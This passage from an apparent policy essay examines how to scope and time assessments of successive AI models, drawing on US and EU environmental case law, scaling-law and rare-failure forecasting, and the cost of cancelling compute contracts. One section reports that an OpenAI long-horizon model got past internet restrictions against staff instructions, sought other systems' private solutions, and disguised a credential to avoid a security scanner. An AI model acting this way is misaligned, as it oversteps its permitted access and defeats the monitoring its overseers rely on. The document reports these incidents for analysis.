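The legal basis for such cases has since weakened. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 added programme reviews to the environmental Act for the first time. It defines them as documents that analyse the effects of a policy, programme, plan or group of related actions. An agency may rely on a review for five years without repeating the analysis, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information, and for longer if it re-examines the analysis and its assumptions. But the statute sets no rule for when an agency must write one. In February 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations, with effect from April, which ended the government-wide rule on research programmes. Each agency now works from the statute, its own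 procedures and the case law.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court had found the rail regulator's environmental impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, inadequate, partly because it did not fully examine the extra drilling in the basin and the refining of the oil elsewhere. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency need not assess the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one before it, even if it can foresee those effects. He also told courts to defer substantially to agencies about where to draw the line.

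The ruling leaves *Kleppe* in place and does not deal with research programmes, but it makes Wright's surviving argument harder to use. A research agency could now answer that any plants built with its technology would be separate projects, years away and under others' control. The Atomic Energy Commission would have struggled to argue this, since it also licensed reactors. So the 1973 ruling is a better guide to when assessment should begin than to what a US court would order today.

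### Consent in stages in Europe

In European law, the question is which of several decisions actually allows a project to go ahead. The leading case is *Wells* (C-201/02), which the European Court of Justice decided in 2004. A quarry in Britain had a mining permission from 1947 but had lain dormant for years. A 1991 law required the owners to have new working conditions approved before they could restart work. The authorities approved the conditions without an environmental assessment, and Delena Wells, who lived nearby, challenged the approval. The court agreed with her that it amounted to a new consent.

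*Wells* also gave a general rule for consent in stages. Where a principal decision sets limits and a later decision carries it out within those limits, the authorities must assess the effects at the time of the principal decision. They may leave an effect to the later stage only if they could not have identified it earlier. Whoever wants to wait must therefore justify the delay, somewhat as Wright required when he asked agencies for written reasons.

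European judges have also been stricter than American ones about splitting projects. *Commission v Ireland* (1999) concerned national size limits that exempted small projects, such as peat extraction, from assessment. The court held that a country may not exempt every project of a certain type if together they are likely to have significant effects. In *Commission v Spain* (2004), Spain had treated about 13 kilometres of railway as a local improvement, although it was part of a line about 250 kilometres long. The court pointed out that if governments could divide long lines into short sections, no long line would ever need an assessment.

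A 2001 EU directive requires public authorities to assess certain plans and programmes, in fields that include energy, industry, transport and land use, when these set the framework for later decisions on projects. The authority must carry out the assessment while it prepares the plan and before it adopts it, and must describe the reasonable alternatives. This comes closer than present US law to a duty to assess programmes early. But the directive covers only plans that public authorities prepare or adopt under legal or administrative rules, so it does not cover a company's plan for its next three models.

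The rule in *Wells* suits the phases of a single model. If a developer fixes a model's size, data and intended uses before the main training run, that is arguably the principal decision, and later training choices implement it. The rule is less suited to successive models. A successor is usually meant to exceed the limits of the model before it, so approving one generation cannot count as approving the next in principle.

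### Five criteria and a series of models

The cases suggest asking whether the steps follow a common plan, whether one depends on another, whether each would be worth taking alone, whether their effects accumulate, and whether one body decides on them all. Courts have not treated any one of these factors as always sufficient. Applying them to AI models is an argument by analogy with no legal force.

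A published roadmap is the easiest evidence of a common plan to find. OpenAI's two dated stages are more of a plan than the coal region had, but less than the breeder programme had, because so much about the second stage is still open. Powell's practical objection therefore has some force, since a reviewer could assess the goal but only some of the steps towards it. Training schedules, budgets and contracts for computing power would be much better evidence. Companies keep most of these private but may show some to investors, so a reviewer should ask for whatever the investors saw.

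Dependence is clearest where two models share a base, the model produced by pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general model, and a month later released R1, which it had trained from V3's base to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek had also used a model from the R1 series to help train the released version of V3, so each contributed to the other.

The links between generations are usually looser. An older model may write code for its successor, produce practice problems or grade answers. Developers could probably build the successor without this help, but more slowly and at greater cost. The old US definition covered steps that "will not" go ahead without an earlier step as well as those that "cannot", and this distinction matters more as AI does more of the work. A company whose researchers direct several days of AI work for each day of their own could in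 principle do without the AI, but would be unlikely to run the same project on the same timetable.

Sales of one model also help to pay for the next, but this financial link is not enough by itself to make them one programme. Car makers pay for next year's car with this year's sales, and nobody treats all the cars a company will ever make as one project. The pipeline court counted financial ties only alongside physical and functional ones, and the same approach seems right for AI.

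The best argument for counting successive models as separate programmes is that each is useful on its own. Millions of people may use a model that never contributes to a successor, and its developer would probably still want to sell it if all further research stopped. The argument is weaker for other steps. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that it had trained one of them, Maverick, partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training and not yet a product. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers is also hard to justify without the models they are using it to build.

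Computing sites fall in between. A data centre built for a larger successor can also serve customers of existing models, so it would still be useful if the developer cancelled the successor. But without plans for a successor, the developer might have built a smaller one. Reviewers could therefore ask whether the developer would take the present step *in the same form* if it knew the later step would never happen. Asking only whether the step has some other use is not enough, because computing power nearly always has one.

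The effects of successive models plainly accumulate in some respects, such as the electricity that computing sites use. They can also accumulate in a less familiar way, through the pace of research. If each model makes it somewhat quicker to build the next, the combined effect is larger than a test of any one model would show. Powell called effects that reinforce each other "synergistic". The evidence is weakest for this kind of effect, because a developer can count how much work its models do more easily than it can show how much sooner the next model arrived.

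Usually one company decides what to train and when, so a series of models meets the last criterion more easily than the animal research did. The sites are an exception because cloud companies, landlords and lenders may own or finance them. Having one decision-maker is mainly a practical help, because a reviewer needs someone who can answer questions about the whole series and could change it. The coal mines all needed permission from federal officials, but that did not make them one programme.

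### Where the European Commission draws the line around one model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, so the European Commission has had to define what counts as one model. Under its July 2025 guidelines on the scope of those duties, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, as distinct from the smaller experiments before it. Any further development of the model by the same provider, before or after putting it on the market, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

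Under this definition, DeepSeek's R1 would belong to the same lifecycle as V3, despite its different name and abilities. Maverick and Behemoth would be two models because each had its own pre-training run, even though one was distilled from the other. Product names are therefore a poor guide, since a new version number may mean a new pre-training run or more training on the old base, and developers do not always say which.

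The guidelines apply a different rule when another company modifies a model. That company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The same further training can therefore continue an old lifecycle when the original provider does it and start a new one when another company does. This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible, but it would be a strange way to describe technical dependence, since the modified model depends on the original just as much in both cases.

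The Commission's definition helps a programme-level assessment by preventing a developer from splitting a shared base into several "models" and treating each as a fresh start. But the unit it defines begins after the planning and preliminary experiments and ends at the next pre-training run, so a roadmap, a site built for a successor and an older model's help with a newer one all extend beyond it. The Commission was not trying to define a programme, and a reviewer who used its unit for that purpose would be adopting the narrowest definition of one.

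### A product line or a programme?

Developers can reasonably object to a wider unit of assessment. Their plans change, sometimes within months, as results disappoint or a competitor finds a better method. A review of four future models might describe three that nobody builds. MacKinnon's worries about genetic engineering apply here too. The technology is young, its uses are very broad, and opponents could exploit a long review to slow down harmless work. Software developers have also always used old tools to make new ones. Programmers routinely use one version of a compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, to build the next, and this has never seemed a reason to review all future compilers together.

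The compiler example shows that dependence alone does not justify a review. Dependence makes several steps into one undertaking, but there must also be something serious enough to look for, which is why Wright included severity among his factors. Much of the resistance to calling a model series a programme may be about severity. People who expect later models to be modest improvements will see a product line however the models are linked, while those who expect AI to take over much of AI research will think the links are the most important fact about the series.

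A better objection is that plans change, but that is more a reason to assess later steps in less detail than to treat them as separate programmes. The official forecast for breeder reactors collapsed within a few years, but the government was still running one programme. The objection does rule out a review that extends indefinitely into the future. OpenAI's present systems and an automated researcher planned for 2028 are connected enough to assess together, at least in outline. Full recursive self-improvement is closer to the research goal in *Lyng*. A reviewer could examine whether present work makes such self-improvement harder to avoid, but could not usefully describe the systems involved.

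A sensible boundary would include every model built on a shared base, and any successor that has already led the developer to make choices it would not otherwise have made. Training a model chiefly to do AI research would count as such a choice, as would building a site larger than existing models need, but mentioning a future model in an interview would not. The boundary would extend further as the developer made more commitments. This would avoid the worst consequence of *Kleppe*, that later steps are not assessed until they become formal proposals. However, assessors would need to see internal plans, and a company that wanted a narrow review would have an incentive to write less down.

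### One developer or the whole industry

Some of the effects people worry about most do not come from any single company. Developers learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff, buy similar chips and react to each other's releases. If five companies each decide that their own contribution to a risk is small, all five reviews may be accurate and still miss the total risk. The European court made much the same objection in the Irish case.

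The criteria nevertheless favour treating a single developer's work, rather than the whole industry's, as the programme. Competitors do not have a common plan, and most would continue if one stopped. Powell gave no weight to the coal mines' similar methods, and similar training methods are no better evidence of a common programme. It would also be unclear who should write an industry-wide assessment or change plans in response to it.

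The coal case suggests that the wider review could instead examine a government policy. The national leasing policy was one programme, although the mines were not, and the statement on that policy could consider mining across the whole country. A public policy on AI could be reviewed in the same way. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy named four of its own sites where it wanted private companies to build AI data centres, which clearly resembles leasing federal coal. A review of such a policy could look at several developers together, because the government's decision would affect them all. It would reveal much more about the use of land and electricity than about the models.

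A review of one developer has a corresponding weakness. When the reviewer considers slower development as an alternative, the company can answer that competitors would take its place, so slowing down would change who built the next model without making anyone safer. That may be true, but the reviewer cannot check it by examining one company. The coal companies could have made the same argument about each other, and it could be tested at the level of the leasing policy, because the department could change the terms for all of them at once.

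## What can be forecast before a later stage is built?

Once assessors have decided which steps belong to a programme, they have to describe the ones nobody has taken yet. Wright asked the Atomic Energy Commission for reasonable forecasts but did not expect it to foresee the unforeseeable. What an AI developer can reasonably forecast varies. Developers can predict a future model's average error quite well from much smaller training runs, but their forecasts of test scores are rougher. Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to forecast which new abilities a model will have, or how it will misbehave when people give it real work.

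### Scaling laws and the floor under the error

In pre-training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) by giving a probability to every candidate. Developers measure its error as log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, and average the results. A model would score zero if it always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it always gave it a probability of 0.5.

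Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known scaling law for this error in 2022, and Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, write it as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results of smaller runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become, because text is never fully predictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which name a novelist will choose for a character.

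Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetical operations. If the developer increases N and D in the right balance, the law therefore reduces to a simpler one in terms of computing power C:

L(C) = E + k/C^γ

The forecast depends on the floor. Suppose a developer trains two models, the second with ten times the computing power of the first, and measures errors of 1.00 and 0.90. If there is no floor, the error follows a pure power law and each tenfold step multiplies it by 0.9, so the next two steps give 0.81 and 0.73. If there is a floor of 0.50, only the part of the error above it can shrink. That part has gone from 0.50 to 0.40, a factor of 0.8, so the next two steps leave 0.32 and 0.26 above the floor, for total errors of 0.82 and 0.76.

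| Assumed floor | Error after the next tenfold step | Error after the one following | Computing power needed to reach 0.76, relative to the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.73 | about 40 times |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.76 | about 85 times |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 | about 930 times |

All three laws fit the two measured runs perfectly. Their predictions one step ahead hardly differ, so a third run might not show which law is right if the measurements are a little noisy. Two steps ahead, the predicted errors are still close, but the amounts of computing power needed to reach the same error differ more than twentyfold. An assessor would therefore get a different answer from each law about when the developer would reach 0.76 or what it would cost.

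Real developers fit their scaling laws to many small runs, which narrows the range, but the fits have still changed over time. Pimpale and colleagues recount that Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models in 2020 that held over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues improved the constants in 2022, and another group repeated that work in 2024 and refined the constants again.

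A scaling law's predictions also depend on the developer using much the same design and data. If researchers find a better design or better data, the model will reach a lower error than the old law predicts for the same computing power. This matters little for a model whose design the developer has already settled and tested at small scale, but much more for the model after that.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average error would not show what the model can do. If the model's probability for a correct token rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its error on that token falls from 0.51 to 0.11, even though the token was its first choice both times. A lower average error may reflect greater confidence in answers the model already had or a new ability, and the average does not distinguish between them.

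### From error to ability

OpenAI tried to forecast both GPT-4's error and its ability. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor on error to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the law closely predicted GPT-4's final error on OpenAI's own code. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve. This forecast also worked well, but it left out the hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones.

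The same report gave an example of a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones at a task that involved judging whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 did far better than any of them, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

Researchers have disagreed about how often models gain abilities unexpectedly as they grow. In 2022 Srivastava and colleagues noticed that models' scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed low as the models grew and then jumped. Wei and colleagues called abilities that appeared this way "emergent". A year later Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps depended on how researchers scored the answers.

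If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time. If a larger model halves the error rate on each token, and a still larger one halves it again, the share of fully correct answers rises to 35 percent and then to 60 percent. A forecaster who counts only complete answers sees an ability appear with little warning, even though tracking individual tokens would have shown steady progress.

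Schaeffer's argument suggests that a better measure would have given forecasters warning, but they would have had to know which ability to measure before it appeared. For dangerous abilities, partial success often doesn't count either, since a program that gets 80 percent of the way to breaking into a server does not break in. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, objected more bluntly, repeating the view that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard test text. That is an overstatement, because models with lower error do tend to be more capable, but nobody could have predicted from the error what people would find GPT-3 useful for.

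Owen (2024) reached a conclusion between the two camps, which Pimpale and colleagues summarise. He found that researchers could use computing power to predict models' average performance across BIG-Bench, but not their performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for assessors, because the danger usually lies in particular tasks.

### Forecasting what agents will achieve

More recent work tries to forecast how well agents will do, often without knowing how much computing power the developers used. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods. The simplest ones predict a test score directly from a model's release date or its computing power. The others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert that into a test score. One such measure is the Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, which here comes from a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the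 better one. In this version the forecast has two steps:

rating = a + b × (release date)

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × rating))

The rating rises in a straight line over time, while the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100 percent.

To check the methods, the researchers sorted 38 existing models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and tested it on the next, then fitted it to the first two groups and tested it on the third, and so on. The method that used dates and Elo ratings typically missed the best models' scores by about ten percentage points. A method that replaced the ratings with a summary of the models' other test scores typically missed by about eight. Release dates worked better than computing power in both methods. The researchers suggest that release dates reflect improvements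 in design as well as growth in computing power.

They then used the Elo method to forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, they expected 54 percent from agents with simple tools and 87 percent from the best available set-ups. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they expected 55 and 66 percent respectively. On RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts at research engineering, they expected a score of 0.73, where 1 is the experts' baseline.

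The higher software forecast, 87 percent, was somewhat too optimistic but within the method's usual error. Anthropic reported a score of about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available that January. The gap between 54 and 87 percent is more worrying for an assessor, because it comes from the tools and instructions that people build around a model, which they can keep improving after the developer has finished training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the repairs with the researchers' simple tools and 62 percent with the best public set-up.

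Uncertainty also grows very quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. The researchers' best guess was that agents would match the human baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, but their 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They had tested their methods over periods as short as two months and warned that they had little evidence about longer ones. They had also fitted their methods almost entirely to models that improved mainly through pre-training, just as developers were starting to train models to reason at length before answering.

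Human judgement has not been a dependable substitute for trend lines. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. An assessment that relied on either group would have treated this result as unlikely, although one event cannot show that a forecast of 9 percent was unreasonable.

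### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous output, a test with 900 requests has less than a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. But a dangerous output is more likely than not to appear at least once in 90,000 requests, and almost certain to appear in a million.

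Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests in which none of them occur. They do not just record whether a request produced the bad output. They estimate the probability p that it would do so, which may be tiny, and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the riskiest requests, theory suggests a simple relationship:

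log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that about one request in n exceeds. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to much larger n. This lets them estimate how risky the worst of, say, 90,000 requests will be, even though nobody has tried that many.

They applied the method to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for a more conventional statistical method. It also predicted fairly well when some combination of instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking answer, although the questions were artificial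 and multiple-choice.

This is useful evidence that a clean test result may not be conclusive. However, the method requires a model to test, so it can inform the decision whether to release a model but not whether to train it. It also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will make later. The researchers did not examine what happens when users find new uses for a model or when attackers adapt to it. A later stage of a programme would change both the model and its uses.

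### Pachocki's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements relating error to ability across its own series of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern system's abilities come from training a very large predictor on a very large body of data, and that later techniques mainly harness what that training produces. If so, the pre-trained model's error should be the best single guide to what later stages will be able to do.

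Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set. GPT-4 had about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and Pachocki writes that "groundbreaking results" began when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76.

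If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. The probability rises to 40 percent at 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76. This modest-sounding increase accompanied the change from fluent conversation to original mathematics.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50 percent, but he says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. An assessor could therefore use the forecast to decide roughly when to test, but not which abilities to test for. He also says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. OpenAI noticed the pattern afterwards, from a handful of models.

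Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the figures but doubts how much they explain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but points out that everything about the models was improving together, so the lower error may not have caused the leap. He also notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pre-training error between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because OpenAI had improved the training that follows pre-training and taught its models to reason at length. Anyone who had judged the programme by its pre-training error over those years would have thought it had stalled.

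Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. Mint's *Explained* (2026) quotes his list, which also says that perplexity is hard to compare between developers that use different data and has no direct link to a task people care about. The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach. He writes that as models approach this floor, progress on perplexity will appear to slow, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

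The share of avoidable error that a new model removes depends on the floor. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's test set is 0.50. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 then removes about a quarter of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement removes nearly two-thirds. Both floors are invented, and even a known floor would not prove that removing more of the avoidable error means a larger gain in ability. But without a known floor, an assessor can't tell whether the next step is ordinary for the series or much larger than usual.

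The measurements have problems. OpenAI took the test data from its own internal code, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits it had little test data.

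Comparison between companies is at least feasible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the result for the pre-trained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that others could report error per byte, which does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens, though they would also need new shared test data.

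Dates are harder to forecast than levels. Pachocki says OpenAI's error began to fall much faster in 2026, which he attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power and only partly to automation. He thinks AI-driven research could bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If that happened, the training recipe would keep changing and scaling laws fitted to today's models would become obsolete. He also expects current methods of auditing models' behaviour to work less well as models become more aware that they are being tested. These worries led him to propose that developers agree on common limits. For the same reasons, evidence from existing models may become a poorer guide to later ones.

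### Failures that the tests did not catch

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which forecasts and tests both fell short. The company let some of its staff use, under monitoring, a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model then failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions that came with the task, which were to submit results to a public website. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems'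 private solutions to a problem, and disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, because actions that each looked acceptable could form an unacceptable sequence. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. All of this is OpenAI's assessment of its own work.

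A careful reviewer could have anticipated part of this. A model that works for days instead of minutes will meet more obstacles, have more time to look for ways around them, and take more steps that nobody checks. That would have been reason enough to ask for tests with long tasks before staff used the model. The reviewer could not have predicted the conflicting instructions or the weakness in the restrictions. The method of Jones and colleagues would not have helped much either, because the problem was that the tests were designed for models that did shorter work, not that they contained too few requests.

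Tests of a finished model give better evidence than forecasts do, but OpenAI built its tests around the failures of earlier models, so they were partly forecasts themselves. This also weakens the idea that an assessor can wait for the model and then rely on testing.

### One stage ahead and two stages ahead

After a developer has settled the design of its next model and finished the small trial runs, but before the main run begins, an assessor could give fairly narrow ranges for the model's pre-training error and for the computing power, electricity and money it will need. For tests that existing models already partly pass, the assessor could give a likely range of scores, perhaps twenty points wide, with separate figures for simple and elaborate tools. The assessor could also reasonably expect the known failures of existing models to recur unless the developer has fixed them, and ask whether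 planned changes, such as longer working periods, will make them more or less likely. The assessor could not estimate how often a rare failure will occur until the model exists, and should state plainly that the model may have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

The model after next is harder to forecast because its design will depend on how the next one turns out and, increasingly, on that model's help. An assessor could still describe the resources the developer plans to commit, since contracts and building work often have to start early. Any forecast of the model's error would have to be a wide range, with one version for each plausible floor on that error and another in case researchers find a better training recipe. A single date, a list of abilities or a precise probability of a particular failure would be guesswork.

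For later stages, conditional statements are much more reliable than predictions of timing. OpenAI intends its automated researcher to advance deep learning itself. An assessor can examine what would follow if such a system worked without knowing when it will. For example, the assessor can ask how many people would be needed to check its research, or which safeguards would fail if it could find weaknesses in them faster than staff could repair them. The assessor can also compare the plan with alternatives, such as a narrower or slower system, because these differ in what the developer is trying to build as well as in how well it will work.

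In the case of the breeder reactor, the Atomic Energy Commission misjudged the number of reactors more than the effects of each one. An AI developer has nearly the opposite problem, because it largely decides the number and size of its own training runs but knows much less about the effects of each model. It should therefore publish a range for what its models might do and examine the high end as carefully as the middle, because safeguards designed for the middle will come too late if the next model is more capable than expected.

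## When does a programme become costly to redirect?

An assessor who waits will usually know more, and waiting does harm only if the developer loses options in the meantime. This is why Wright included irretrievable commitments among his four factors. When to assess therefore depends partly on how hard it is to change course at each stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, delayed or cancelled parts of their work in 2026, which provides some evidence about how hard this is.

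### The value of keeping a choice open

The standard economic treatment of this problem comes from two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or in ten years, and the valley can never be restored once the dam is built. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, because it can act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value. Henry showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither result depends on the planner disliking risk.

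In its simplest form, the argument for waiting assumes that new information arrives whether or not anyone builds the dam. That assumption may not hold for AI, because much of what developers know about a model's dangers comes from training it, and a developer that waited might learn little. That is a reason to prefer small, easily reversed steps that developers can learn from, as Collingridge recommended, over a general delay. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, because a company may lose a lead it cannot regain, and a sick person may die before a useful drug arrives.

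### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the next stage of a programme is worth 10 if it is safe and costs 30 if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 0.2. Going ahead without an assessment is worth, on average:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

An early assessment costs 1 and catches half of the unsafe cases, at a time when stopping is free. The other half go ahead and do harm:

0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 4

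A late assessment also costs 1 but catches every unsafe case. By then, however, stopping has a cost, K:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × K − 1 = 7 − 0.2K

If the developer pays for both assessments, it stops half of the unsafe cases for free and the other half at cost K:

0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × K − 2 = 6 − 0.1K

| Cost of stopping late (K) | No assessment | Early only | Late only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
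| 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If stopping late costs less than 10, the late assessment alone is enough. Between 10 and 20, doing both assessments is best. Above 20, the early assessment alone is enough, because the late one adds less than it costs. If the developer can have only one assessment, the early one is better once stopping late costs more than 15.

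Once K passes 25, a late assessment on its own is worse than none. Once K passes 30, a developer that discovers the stage is unsafe would do better to carry on, because stopping would cost more than the harm. This is Wright's point about investment compelling use. The developer will prefer to carry on at a lower K if other people bear most of the harm. If it would suffer only 10 of the 30, it would prefer to carry on once K passed 10, even though stopping would be better overall until K reached 30. When K is between 10 and 30, even a perfect late assessment changes nothing unless someone else can order the developer to stop.

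These results depend on the generous assumptions that the assessments take no time, stopping prevents all the harm, and the developer cares only about averages. The most doubtful assumption is that the early assessment never raises a false alarm. Wrongly stopping a safe stage would lose 10, so if the assessment stopped a quarter of the safe stages, its value would fall from 4 to 2 and the developer might as well skip it. But if it raises no false alarms, it only needs to catch more than a sixth of the unsafe cases to be worth running.

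### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of K, but Anthropic had to disclose many of its commitments when it prepared to go public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Leases that Anthropic has signed but that have not yet begun make up $451.2 billion of the total, according to a broker's report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026).

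The total overstates how firmly Anthropic has committed itself. For example, its agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that this figure is a ceiling and that the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, so the notice period would cost it roughly $9 billion, a small fraction of the maximum.

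Other contracts are much harder to leave. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $47.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. The same article describes a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud company, that either side can now cancel because a deadline for leasing a site has passed, though Anthropic says it does not currently intend to.

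Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights, which suggests that about three-quarters is firm. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reached a similar proportion from a confidential draft, which showed that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of a planned $518 billion, or would have to pay it regardless of use.

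OpenAI's plans are harder to sort because it has filed its prospectus confidentially. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but a reviewer would still need the contracts rather than the announcements.

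### Can the machines do something else?

The parts stored for Clinch River were useful only for a breeder reactor, whereas an AI developer can use the same chips to train a different model, test safeguards or answer customers' requests. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers and said they wanted more than it could supply. If it had stopped a large training run then, it could probably have sold much of the freed capacity. Similarly, when OpenAI cut reinforcement learning work on Astra in August, it largely replaced it with work on other models.

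Uses outside AI are more limited. Buildings and grid connections could serve other kinds of computing, and graphics chips can run scientific simulations. But chip designers have optimised recent hardware for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, while many simulations need high precision. Non-AI customers also seem unlikely to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity. One developer in difficulty could probably pass its leases to a competitor. But if the whole industry slowed at once, few companies would want the leases, and each company would find its commitments more costly to escape than they appeared in its accounts.

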